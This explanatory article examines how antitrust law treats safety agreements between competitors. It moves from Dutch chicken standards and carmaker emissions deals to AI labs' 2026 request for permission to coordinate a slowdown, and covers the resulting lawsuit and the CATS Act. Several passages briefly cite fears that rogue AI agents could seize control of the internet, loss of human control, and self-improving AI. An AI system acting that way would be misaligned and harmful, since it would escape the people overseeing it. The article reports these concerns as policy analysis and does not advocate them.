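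If every tank-truck operator in Oklahoma agreed to fit Groendyke's $150 lamp, customers would barely notice the cost, and few enforcers would object. If the operators also agreed on a surcharge to pay for the lamps, that would be price fixing, which is a crime in the United States however small the surcharge. An agreement to scrap every trailer without a lamp would be harder to judge, because it would leave customers with fewer trucks and probably higher rates.

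Competition enforcers have good reason to be suspicious when rivals meet to discuss safety or pollution, because the rivals may agree to do no more than the law requires. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over an agreement with Daimler on the size of the tanks for AdBlue, a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust. The three companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, but had in effect assured one another that none of them would compete by doing so. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel.

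### The Sherman Act and the engineers' safety defence

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, outlaws "every" contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Every contract restrains somebody, so courts read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. They have two main ways of deciding which restraints are unreasonable.

Some agreements are illegal "per se", or automatically. If competitors fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, a court will usually presume harm and refuse to hear any justification. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", studying the industry and weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that most US cases fall under the rule of reason, but that an agreement to pause development could look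 like an output restriction and so risk being ruled illegal per se.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) left defendants very little room to argue safety under the rule of reason. The society's code of ethics forbade its 69,000 members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The government sued in 1972. The society replied that competitive bidding would push fees down and tempt engineers to do inferior work, which would endanger the people who used their buildings and bridges.

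The trial court had not investigated whether this was true, and the Supreme Court held that it did not need to. Under the rule of reason, a court considers only whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. The society's ban could protect quality only by keeping fees up, so the defence amounted to an admission that the ban suppressed competition. Congress had decided that competition benefits quality and safety as well as price, and a court could not reopen that decision for one profession. So many products can injure people, from cars to medicines, that an exception for dangerous ones would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". An industry that wanted an exception would have to ask Congress.

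The ruling still allows individual caution. A client who cares more about quality than price can ignore price, and Congress had told federal agencies to choose engineers much as the society wanted. The society broke the law by imposing that choice on every client. In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court also accepted that sellers may, for safety reasons, restrict how a product is marketed, provided the restriction does not harm competition and is secondary to a genuine aim of protecting the public. Two justices thought the majority had gone too far in suggesting that a professional ethics rule is unlawful whenever its overall effect is anticompetitive.

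On this reasoning, rivals can defend a common safety test by showing that it helps buyers compare products, but they will struggle to defend an agreement that saves lives and raises prices, even if the lives saved are worth far more than the added expense. This is a strange result for anyone who puts safety first, but allowing rivals to defend such agreements on safety grounds would require judges to decide how much competition is safe in each industry.

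The risk is greater because many parties can sue. The Justice Department can bring civil or criminal cases, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil ones, and state attorneys general can sue under federal or state law. Customers and competitors bring most antitrust suits, and those who win can normally collect three times their losses.

### Article 101 and the Chicken of Tomorrow

The EU's equivalent is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Paragraph 1 bans agreements that restrict competition, and paragraph 3 exempts those that meet four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must get a fair share of the benefit. The restrictions must be indispensable to achieving that benefit, and enough competition must remain. This leaves more room for safety arguments than US law does,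 because progress can include benefits other than stronger competition. Firms normally judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies, and bear the risk of being wrong.

In January 2015, the Dutch competition authority, ACM, published an analysis of an industry agreement on chicken welfare. Poultry farmers, meat processors and supermarkets had agreed in 2013 on a minimum standard called the Chicken of Tomorrow, which was to replace ordinary chicken in Dutch supermarkets by 2020. The birds would be a slower-growing breed and have at least six hours of unbroken darkness a day. Farmers would keep 19 birds per square metre instead of 21, and the birds would live for 45 days instead of 40 (van der Veer 2015, *Valuing Sustainability*). Supermarkets could still sell chicken raised to higher standards, but nothing below the new one.

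The supermarkets involved sold about 95% of the chicken that Dutch consumers bought, so the plan clearly restricted competition, and the authority assessed it against the four conditions. To measure the benefits, it surveyed more than 1,600 consumers using conjoint analysis, in which people choose between imaginary products that differ in price and other features. If someone prefers a €10 chicken that had more space to an €8 one that had less, the extra space is worth at least €2 to them. The authority then compared these values with the expected rise in cost.

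| Effect of the plan | Euros per kilo of chicken fillet |
| --- | --- |
| Value to consumers of better animal welfare | 0.68 |
| Value of environmental benefits | 0.14 |
| Value of public health benefits | 0.00 |
| Total benefit | 0.82 |
| Extra cost | 1.46 |
| Net loss to consumers | 0.64 |

ACM counted no public health benefit because farmers were going to meet the target for reducing antibiotics anyway. The plan's costs exceeded its benefits, so it failed the first condition, and there was no net benefit of which consumers could receive a fair share. ACM also doubted that the agreement was necessary, since supermarkets were already competing to sell chicken with welfare labels. Chris Fonteijn, its chairman, said in ACM's *Industry-wide arrangements for the so-called Chicken of Tomorrow restrict competition* that consumers would pay more for sustainable chicken if they knew how farmers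 had produced it.

Both the cost and benefit estimates are open to challenge. The cost figure came from Peter van Horne, a poultry economist, who objected to how the authority used it, according to Pluimveeweb's *Kritiek op ACM-rapport Kip van Morgen*. He calculated the extra cost to supermarkets, which might not pass all of it on to shoppers. He also assigned the whole cost to fillet, although the farmer raises the entire bird. On the authority's own estimate of the benefits, shoppers would have gained overall if supermarkets had added less than 56% of that cost (0.82 ÷ 1.46) to the price of fillet. Moving some of the cost to legs and wings would not reduce the total, but buyers of those cuts may value welfare too.

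Consumers in the survey also said they would pay almost €12 extra per kilo for fillet with one star from the Better Life label, a welfare scheme run by the Dutch animal protection society. That was more than the fillet actually cost, yet it had only a small market share. The authority concluded that sellers were explaining the label badly, but it seems at least as likely that people are more generous in surveys than in shops. If so, the 68 cents may also have been too high, which would strengthen the case against the plan but weaken confidence in this way of deciding.

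Anna Gerbrandy, a professor of competition law, thought the authority's idea of consumer welfare was too narrow, according to Pluimveeweb's *Natuur & Milieu*. The authority counted the chickens' suffering only as far as shoppers would pay to reduce it. This is a serious limitation for safety agreements, because the people at risk are often not the customers. A company that buys fuel from Groendyke gains almost nothing when fewer motorists drive into the back of the trailer, so fuel buyers in a survey would value the lamp at close to zero. Van der Veer made the related point that causes the public has barely heard of would fail such a test, however worthwhile.

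The European Commission has since relaxed this a little. Under its 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors, it accepts collective benefits, such as cleaner air, that buyers receive whether or not they would have paid for them. But the people who benefit must still overlap substantially with the people who buy the product.

### What happened to the chickens

The industry shelved the plan, but chicken welfare still improved. In 2016 and 2017 the Dutch supermarket chains each replaced ordinary fresh chicken with a slower-growing variety of their own. ACM's *Welzijn kip van nu en 'Kip van Morgen'* (2020) found that almost all of this chicken met or exceeded the standard in the blocked agreement. Jumbo's birds, for example, lived for 49 days at 13.5 birds per square metre. The share of fresh chicken carrying an independent welfare or organic label rose from 11% in 2014 to 21% in 2018,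 then fell to 19.4% in 2019. Shoppers paid a larger price increase than the one predicted for the Chicken of Tomorrow, but the welfare improvement was also larger.

This counts against the claim that firms can raise standards only by acting together. In 2015, Van der Veer argued that the existing welfare labels proved little, because they served a minority who cared about quality, and any supermarket that dropped its cheapest chicken would lose the shoppers who cared about price. The prediction was reasonable, but within three years every large chain had dropped its cheapest chicken.

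It is less clear that the supermarkets acted independently. ACM acknowledged that they might have kept to the spirit of the agreement despite its ruling, or at least used the agreement as a common target. They had spent two years telling one another what they intended to do by 2020. ACM also could not say whether welfare would have improved faster with its approval. Its press release, *Dutch supermarkets offer chicken meat that is more sustainable*, left out these reservations and quoted ACM's chairman saying that businesses had been "perfectly able to switch of their own accord". About 65 to 70% of Dutch broiler chickens went to export or catering, and these still came from fast-growing breeds.

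### Article 210a: an exemption for farm agreements

In December 2021 the EU gave farmers a wider exemption, Article 210a of its regulation on agricultural markets. The law firm Clark Hill describes it as significantly more permissive than the general exception.

At least one party to the agreement must be a producer of farm products, though processors and retailers can join. The agreement must concern the production or sale of those products and apply a standard higher than EU or national law requires. The standard must serve one of the aims listed in the article, which are protecting the environment, reducing pesticide use or the danger of antimicrobial resistance, and improving animal health and welfare. As Slaughter and May, another law firm, explains, any restriction of competition must also be indispensable to achieving the aim.

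The article does not require the parties to show that consumers get a fair share of the benefit. Farmers who proposed the Chicken of Tomorrow today would therefore not have to prove that shoppers valued it at more than €1.46 a kilo. They would still have to prove that the agreement was indispensable, and the supermarkets' later conduct suggests that the farmers might fail to do so. Authorities can also order the parties to change or end an agreement that threatens to eliminate competition.

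Producers may rely on the article without seeking approval, but they can request an opinion from the Commission, which has four months to give one. The first request came from the producers of Pays d'Oc wines in southern France on 25 March 2025. The Commission issued its opinion on 15 July and published it two weeks later, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes its first opinion on the compatibility of a sustainability agreement* (2025). Mondaq, a legal news site, reported that the Commission found the agreement met every condition.

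The wine producers wanted to publish indicative prices for bulk wine that met organic standards or those of HVE, a French environmental certificate. Vitisphere's *Pays d'Oc to set indicative prices for its organic and HVE-certified wines* (2025) reports that the permission lasts two years and that the prices are not binding. The justification is presumably that growers will give up certification if buyers do not pay enough to cover it. Even so, the first formal use of an exemption for higher standards was an agreement about prices, the kind of agreement between rivals that competition authorities distrust most. The same request would probably have failed in the United States, where the Supreme Court had rejected a bar association's minimum fees for lawyers even before it ruled against the engineers.

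### The four carmakers and California

The engineers wanted to avoid price competition, whereas Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed on something much closer to a safety standard. In July 2019 they and California's air regulator announced that the four companies would cut the greenhouse gas emissions of their new cars nationwide by 3.7% a year for model years 2022 to 2026. This was less demanding than the existing federal standards, which required cuts of nearly 5% a year, but stricter than the freeze at 2020 levels that the Trump administration had proposed.

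In August 2019 the Justice Department's antitrust division wrote to the four companies to ask whether the deal broke competition law. The answer depended largely on whether the companies had agreed with each other or only with California. If each had negotiated separately with the state, there might be no agreement between competitors. If they had first settled among themselves how clean their cars would be, they had jointly limited the choice of cars on sale, and California's approval would not necessarily excuse them.

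Two doctrines offered partial protection. Companies may lobby a government together, even for rules that harm competition. They may also follow a state policy that replaces competition with regulation, if the state has clearly expressed the policy and actively supervises it. A voluntary deal fits neither doctrine very well, because the companies were promising to act themselves rather than only asking California to act, and no law required them to.

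The case against the four carmakers looked weak. Together they had less than a third of the US market, so a buyer who wanted a cheaper or less fuel-efficient car could buy from another company. Each company also remained free to decide its own prices, models and technology. Makan Delrahim, who led the antitrust division, argued at the time that good intentions do not excuse collusion. He was right, and the Supreme Court had said the same in the engineers' case, but that principle does not settle whether the carmakers had colluded.

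The department closed the investigation in February 2020 without taking action, so it set no precedent. In June John Elias, a career lawyer in the division, told a House committee that the division's political leaders had ordered the investigation the day after President Trump attacked the deal on Twitter. If he was right, the case shows more about how a hostile administration can use antitrust law than about what the law forbids. In August 2020 the four companies and Volvo each signed their own binding agreement with California.

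An agreement to exceed the legal minimum probably carries the least risk under competition law if each firm signs a separate contract with a regulator. Some risk remains, because a court can infer an agreement between competitors if each signs only because it knows the others will.

### US tools short of a new exemption

Until December 2024, US firms could also consult guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which the Justice Department and the FTC had issued in 2000. These included "safety zones", such as one for collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market. The agencies withdrew the guidelines because they relied on outdated policy, according to Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what should replace the guidelines.

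Several other tools remain, and their protection differs a great deal.

| Tool | What it protects against | What it leaves exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business review letter | A Justice Department lawsuit, unless the department changes its mind | Suits by the FTC, states and private plaintiffs |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Automatic illegality and, after notification, triple damages | Liability under the rule of reason; most limits on what members sell |
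| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | Federal and state antitrust claims, including private ones | Anything outside the agreement's terms |
| 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity | Federal enforcement, in practice | State and private suits; exchanges of commercial information |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Antitrust claims over sharing cyber threat information | Price fixing, market division, boycotts and exchanges of competitive plans |

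To get a business review letter, a firm describes its plan to the Justice Department, which may reply that it does not intend to sue. The reply covers only the conduct the firm described. The process normally takes months, but in March 2020 the department and the FTC promised to answer pandemic-related requests within seven days of receiving the information they needed. In early April the department cleared five medical distributors, including McKesson and Cardinal Health, to work together under federal direction to find and deliver protective equipment. Later letters covered medicine distribution and information-sharing between drug companies about capacity to make antibody treatments.

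Singh, who wants an AI security consortium led by Anthropic to use the procedure, cites the pandemic letters as proof that it can work quickly. It can, but those requests were easy to approve because the firms wanted to supply more of something the country badly needed, and competition authorities exist to prevent shortages. Firms that wanted to sell less, or later, for the sake of safety should expect a slower and less favorable answer.

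The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives limited protection to contracts for joint research, testing and production, and to the work of bodies that develop technical standards. Courts must judge these under the rule of reason. If the parties notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, a plaintiff who later wins an antitrust case against them can recover only actual losses, instead of the usual three times that amount. On a loss of $100 million, that saves the defendants $200 million.

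Competitors can therefore develop a safety test together at fairly low risk. They lose the Act's protection if they then agree that none of them will sell a product that fails the test, because the Act excludes agreements restricting what members market or provide. It also generally excludes limits on members' other research. Excluded agreements may still be legal, but they fall under the ordinary law, and courts may condemn them automatically. Felstead proposes that Congress amend the Act to cover restrictions with a demonstrable link to reducing risk.

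Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers much stronger protection. It lets the government bring competitors together to make a voluntary agreement that serves national defence, which under the Act includes emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. A company that follows the agreement has a defence against civil and criminal antitrust claims, though it must prove in court that it complied. It can also use the agreement as a defence if a customer sues it for breach of contract.

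The government closely controls these agreements. It must sponsor each one, and the Attorney General must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the agreement's purpose. Officials attend the meetings, and the agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the power in August 2020 for an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies in a pandemic, and the Maritime Administration has long used it to secure commercial ships for military transport. The section is not limited to agreements that increase supply, so it could in principle cover a joint decision to withhold something, but the firms would first have to persuade the government that national defence required it.

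The cybersecurity tools are narrower. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC stated that properly designed sharing of technical threat information, such as malware signatures, was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement does not bind courts, but judges may find it persuasive, according to an analysis on Mondaq of AI companies' requests for similar guidance. The statement does not settle whether competitors may coordinate the timing of their releases.

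The 2015 Act turned much of this guidance into law. It exempts private companies from antitrust law when, for cybersecurity purposes, they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures, or help one another prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat. The exemption applies to suits by private plaintiffs as well as by the agencies. Companies still may not use the exchange to share prices, customer lists or future competitive plans.

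The Act has a sunset clause, and Congress has handled its expiry much as the EU handled that of its derogation for message scanning. The Act lapsed on 1 October 2025. Congress revived it in November through a temporary spending law, and early in 2026 extended it to 30 September 2026. That date has passed, and it is uncertain whether Congress has renewed the Act again. If it has not, the exemption does not cover new exchanges, but exchanges companies made while the Act was in force are still protected.

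## AI companies' request for antitrust protection to slow development

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development and asked the US government to let rival companies discuss it without fear of antitrust law. Anthropic doesn't need permission to slow down alone, but its rivals would overtake it and AI would advance almost as fast as before. Amodei therefore wants the leading companies to slow down together. They would be agreeing to hold back their products, which is the kind of agreement competition law treats most harshly. The Dutch supermarkets, by contrast, agreed to sell a better chicken, and the four carmakers promised California cleaner cars.

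### From sharing warnings to pausing together

Sharing technical warnings is the least risky proposal. Chinese developers have been copying American models by distillation, sending a model huge numbers of questions and training a new model on the answers. Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges, according to a summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026). Each American company sees only the attacks on its own models. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* suggests that companies could catch more by comparing suspicious accounts, network origins and patterns of behaviour. The legal risk is low because this is close to the exchange of malware signatures that US agencies accepted in 2014.

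Sharing test results is a little riskier, because a company that warns its rivals about what an unreleased model can do also tells them something about its next product. Companies could go further and agree to run the same safety tests before every release. That agreement would be fairly easy to defend in court, but a promise not to release any model that fails the tests would be harder to defend.

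Agreements about when to release a model carry still more antitrust risk, even when the motive is security. Anthropic at first gave only trusted partners access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills. If several companies have similar models, a Chinese lab needs access to only one of them, so limiting access works only if every company does it. A recent executive order provides for a voluntary 30-day government review before release. A company might accept a 90-day review, but only if its rivals did the same. Just Security warns that courts could treat joint limits on release as restrictions on output, which are often automatically illegal.

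In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) says that a joint pause in all development of new models may be the most valuable safety measure open to the industry, and that it is the one most likely to break antitrust law.

### Why an effective pause looks like a cartel

AI governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have produced the most developed plan for a pause. Under their plan, developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models. The developers then investigate and reduce the danger, and resume work once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

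In the loosest version of the scheme, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. Felstead sees little legal risk in this, because the Sherman Act requires an agreement and the developers haven't made one. But public pressure may not produce a pause. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter calling on every lab to pause its training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

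In a stricter version, the developers sign an agreement to pause. Each would then have more confidence in the others, but every clause that makes the agreement work would also help a plaintiff in an antitrust suit.

| Part of the agreement | Why the pause needs it | What a plaintiff could use it to prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commitment to stop | No company will stop unless it expects its rivals to stop | The rivals made an agreement |
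| Notice of a failed test | The others must know when to stop | The rivals shared plans for unreleased products |
| Verification | A company could train a model in secret and take the lead | The rivals policed one another, as cartel members do |
| Penalties | Breaking the pause could be very profitable | The rivals gave up their freedom to compete |

Leaving out the incriminating clauses wouldn't solve this. Without verification, for example, each company would have to take its rivals' word that they had stopped, and the pause would be almost as fragile as a voluntary one.

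In an intermediate version, each company signs a separate contract with a mutual auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. If company A's model fails a test for biological weapons, the auditor tells B and C to stop work on similar models, even though theirs have not failed any test. Felstead considers this more defensible than a direct agreement, but points out that one firm's failure still suppresses another firm's output. The auditor could keep A's commercial secrets from B and C, but a court could still infer that the three had agreed with one another, as it could if they had signed separate contracts with a regulator.

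### The events of 2026

The Justice Department and the FTC opened their inquiry into new collaboration guidelines in February. The research organisation RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and several free-market policy groups replied that the agencies should give guidance on AI security, according to Just Security. In April the Trump administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation.

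In June, Anthropic raised the possibility of a pause in an essay on AI systems that could design their own successors. It expected to slow down or temporarily stop if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It wanted well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and acknowledged that someone would have to decide what would start and end the pause. It warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

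Amodei's September essay was more urgent. He thought large groups of rogue AI agents might be able to seize control of the internet within six months, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. He wanted the government to mediate between the companies, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI publicly agreed with him on 12 September, the day the essay appeared.

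Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework for safety but disagreed about the waiver, writing that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

The White House was hostile. President Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The companies nevertheless asked for more than Amodei, who had publicly requested only permission to talk. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by 7 October they had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

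In November Amodei proposed legislation in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. His proposals depend much less on an antitrust exemption, because a company that obeys a law does not need its rivals' agreement.

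None of this has yet changed what the companies may lawfully agree. The agencies had issued no guidance on AI security when Just Security published its analysis in August, and there are no reports of any since, or of a business review letter approving a slowdown. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed in September, doesn't change this either. Tam lists it among the administration's voluntary safeguards in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, and a voluntary accord with the White House can't take away a customer's right to sue.

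### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four customers sued in a federal court in northern California on behalf of all paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini. They argue that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed to slow development, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less.

The plaintiffs don't think AI is safe. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said it could "kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs accept that development needs to slow but call Amodei's plan a "shortcut" that replaces each company's accountability with collective restraint. They don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic,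 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

The plaintiffs must therefore prove an agreement, which is difficult. They rely largely on the essay and the three replies on 12 September, though they trace the coordination back to a statement in July about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Courts can infer an agreement from public signals, but an executive who endorses a slower pace has not promised to delay any particular model. Private messages that set out who would delay what would be stronger evidence, and the plaintiffs may look for them in the companies' safety talks. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said in September that OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

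Subscribers who sue must also show that they lost something. To measure the loss, a court would have to compare the models they got with better ones the companies might have released. But even a small loss per subscriber would add up. If 50 million people pay $20 a month, and a court finds that a year's slowdown made their subscriptions worth 5% less, their total loss would be $600 million. Tripled, as is usual in antitrust cases, it would be $1.8 billion. The plaintiffs could collect all of that from any one of the companies.

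The case looks weak on the public evidence, and there are no reports of a ruling. It still shows how exposed the companies are to lawsuits, because somebody sued less than a week after they made the proposal, even though it openly asked for the government's permission.

### Whether the companies need protection

Felstead argues that legal uncertainty discourages useful cooperation even where a court would eventually allow it. A company's chief lawyer has to consider years of litigation, triple damages and state attorneys general who aren't bound by a federal agency's assurances, so it is easier to advise against cooperating. Felstead wants a narrow exemption for AI companies, with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion, rather than a general one, because he considers their market power a real concern.

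The best evidence that antitrust law discourages AI companies from discussing a slowdown comes from the Frontier Model Forum, through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share safety information. Its director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that antitrust concerns had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had kept them from discussing how to counter it. If lawyers are blocking conversations about how to catch foreign developers copying the companies' models, they would be unlikely to approve one about pausing development.

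But companies have other reasons not to cooperate, and antitrust law is a convenient excuse. An article in Just Security, written by people who helped to develop the pending bill, accepts that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, said that companies that could coordinate without legal risk would "lose the excuse for staying silent".

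Many antitrust specialists, including Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who led the two federal antitrust agencies under President Biden, think existing law is enough. Several experts pointed Reuters to the agencies' earlier statement that companies may share information about cybersecurity. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Lehane thought companies did not need a waiver to talk about safety.

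Much of this disagreement comes from people discussing different activities. Lehane was defending conversations, and the agencies' statement covers sharing technical information about threats. Both are probably right that these are lawful, but neither point helps a company that wants to promise its rivals it will not train a larger model this year. Felstead's case is strongest for promises of that kind.

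For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about rivals agreeing to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. Most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the antitrust agencies. One thought the ordinary weighing of benefits and harms could handle legitimate cooperation and suggested that the agencies reply quickly to requests for business review letters, but warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another preferred to leave the law alone and rely on a technical standards body, while accepting that this might discourage some useful cooperation.

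Others disagreed about whether the companies could be trusted at all. One wrote that the major developers had already shown they lack the incentive to make AI safe and that the government should regulate them in advance. At least one was open to an exemption and thought any explicit coordination needed either an exemption or guidance.

The most important answer, though, came from an expert who objected to the idea that existing law allows safety agreements that suppress competition. To allow one, agencies and courts would have to weigh safety against lost competition, which the Supreme Court probably ruled out in the engineers' case. The expert still preferred guidance to a statute, because agencies can withdraw guidance that becomes outdated. But if the Court has ruled out that weighing, guidance can't restore it, because private plaintiffs would still rely on the Court's decision. The objection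 therefore supports legislation more than the expert intended.

### Whether an exemption would protect the leaders

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, gave a different reason for refusing. A few days after Amodei's essay he said, as a personal opinion, that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for both many regulations and an antitrust exemption. Regulations could keep new competitors out, and an exemption would let the established companies stop competing with one another. The administration made the same accusation with the phrase "moat-digging", which appears in the headline of Koenig's article.

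Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable because a leading AI company could benefit commercially from a pause by continuing to sell its current model while spending less on the next one. If only the leaders paused, smaller rivals could catch up, so the leaders would have good reason to want regulation that held back everyone else. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, called the plan the latest attempt by Silicon Valley incumbents to shape the rules. Critics such as Hanley and Rao go further and call the request a ruse.

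A sincere pause would also need the same two parts. Anthropic's warning about the least cautious developers catching up is a safety argument for holding back everyone else. A plan's design therefore can't show whether the companies behind it want safety or profit. More useful questions are who decides when the pause starts and ends, and whether small companies have a say. An independent body that published its reasons would make it harder for the leading companies to set the terms in their own favor. The Frontier Model Forum would be a poor choice because neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up is a member.

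Ferguson also values the speed that Amodei wants to reduce. In August he had described competition between AI developers as "pretty ferocious" and cited near-weekly releases as evidence that it was healthy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). An antitrust enforcer sees frequent releases as a sign that customers have a choice, while Amodei thinks they leave companies too little time to test. Ferguson's worry about entrenched companies does not address Amodei's concern, because a market can be both highly competitive and dangerous.

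Resistance extends beyond the administration. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that legislators and smaller technology companies have also asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest companies.

### The bill that would allow agreed delays

Congress had a bill before it when Amodei asked for his waiver. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), or CATS Act, on 23 July. Nine House members from both parties sponsored a bill of the same name, which went to the Judiciary Committee, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' record of the bill (2026).

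The bill's sponsors present it mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. In *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), Senator Jim Banks's office describes a narrow safe harbour for sharing threat information and coordinating defensive measures. Google endorses the bill in the same press release, mentioning threat intelligence and common standards but not delays. Yet the bill would also let competitors agree to delay or limit the release, training or development of AI.

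The proposed protection for slowing development became broader during drafting. An amendment filed in June in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) protected only the exchange of information or assistance for coordinating strategies to delay AI. Schiff and Banks used almost the same wording in an amendment to the annual defence bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026) for 13 July. Ten days later, their separate bill let companies "coordinate or enter into agreements". A court might have read the earlier wording as protecting companies' discussions but not the agreements that resulted.

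To qualify, the companies must be trying to reduce one of six kinds of risk. These include helping to create biological, nuclear or cyber weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control over an AI system, and AI that improves itself in a way that creates such dangers. Before they start, the companies must write to the Justice Department and identify the specific risk and the limits they propose, but they don't have to wait for an answer. If somebody sues, the companies must prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk, and that no more than an insubstantial part of the action served another aim.

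Amodei's proposal to wait before using a strong model to help build its successor would fit this definition fairly well, because it addresses self-improving AI. A general agreement to slow down because AI is moving too fast would probably not qualify, since it is not tied to a specific risk. The bill also would not cover a pause meant to protect jobs.

The exclusive-purpose requirement is the main protection against abuse, but it also weakens the safe harbour. A company may delay a model both because it is worried about biological weapons and because the delay saves a billion dollars on computing. A plaintiff would demand its internal messages to find out which reason mattered more. The bill could therefore help a company win a lawsuit but still leave it facing the years of litigation that Felstead thinks discourage cooperation.

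The bill's other safeguards have gaps. It preserves the bans on price fixing, dividing markets and boycotts, but that clause covers only sharing information and assistance, not agreed delays. The sponsors may have left delays out because a joint refusal to release a product can resemble a boycott, but they could still have stated that companies may not fix prices during a delay. The notice to the Justice Department is also exempt from public disclosure, so customers and small rivals may never learn that the companies have agreed to hold back a product. Truck operators, by contrast, have to apply publicly for permission to change a lamp. The bill also has no expiry date.

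The Justice Department could ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase overall risk. This power is sensible, but a hostile administration could use it against almost any pause by arguing that China would catch up. Meserole put the American lead over foreign models at four to six months. If Chinese developers kept working at full speed, one delay of 60 to 90 days would use up between a third and three-quarters of that lead.

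Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI in the defence bill, but there is no sign that Congress has enacted one. The CATS Act will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January.

### Which remedy would hold

The remedies on offer differ most in whose lawsuits they would stop.

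| Remedy | Federal agencies | Private plaintiffs | US states | Foreign authorities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agency guidance | Unlikely to sue while it stands | Can sue | Can sue | Can act |
| Business review letter | The Justice Department is unlikely to sue | Can sue | Can sue | Can act |
| CATS Act | Lose if the companies prove their defence, unless the Justice Department shows that the delay increases risk | Lose if the companies prove their defence | Mostly the same as private plaintiffs | Can act |
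| Federal legal duty to pause | Have no case against companies that only obey | Have no case against companies that only obey | The same, because federal law overrides conflicting state law | Can act, but may find no agreement to challenge |

Guidance is the quickest to issue and would be enough for most exchanges of technical information. It would make little difference to a pause, because the four subscribers could have brought their lawsuit whatever the agencies had said. A review letter would not have prevented the lawsuit either. If Amodei was asking for a waiver that stops customers from suing, neither agency can grant it, because neither has a general power to excuse companies from the Sherman Act.

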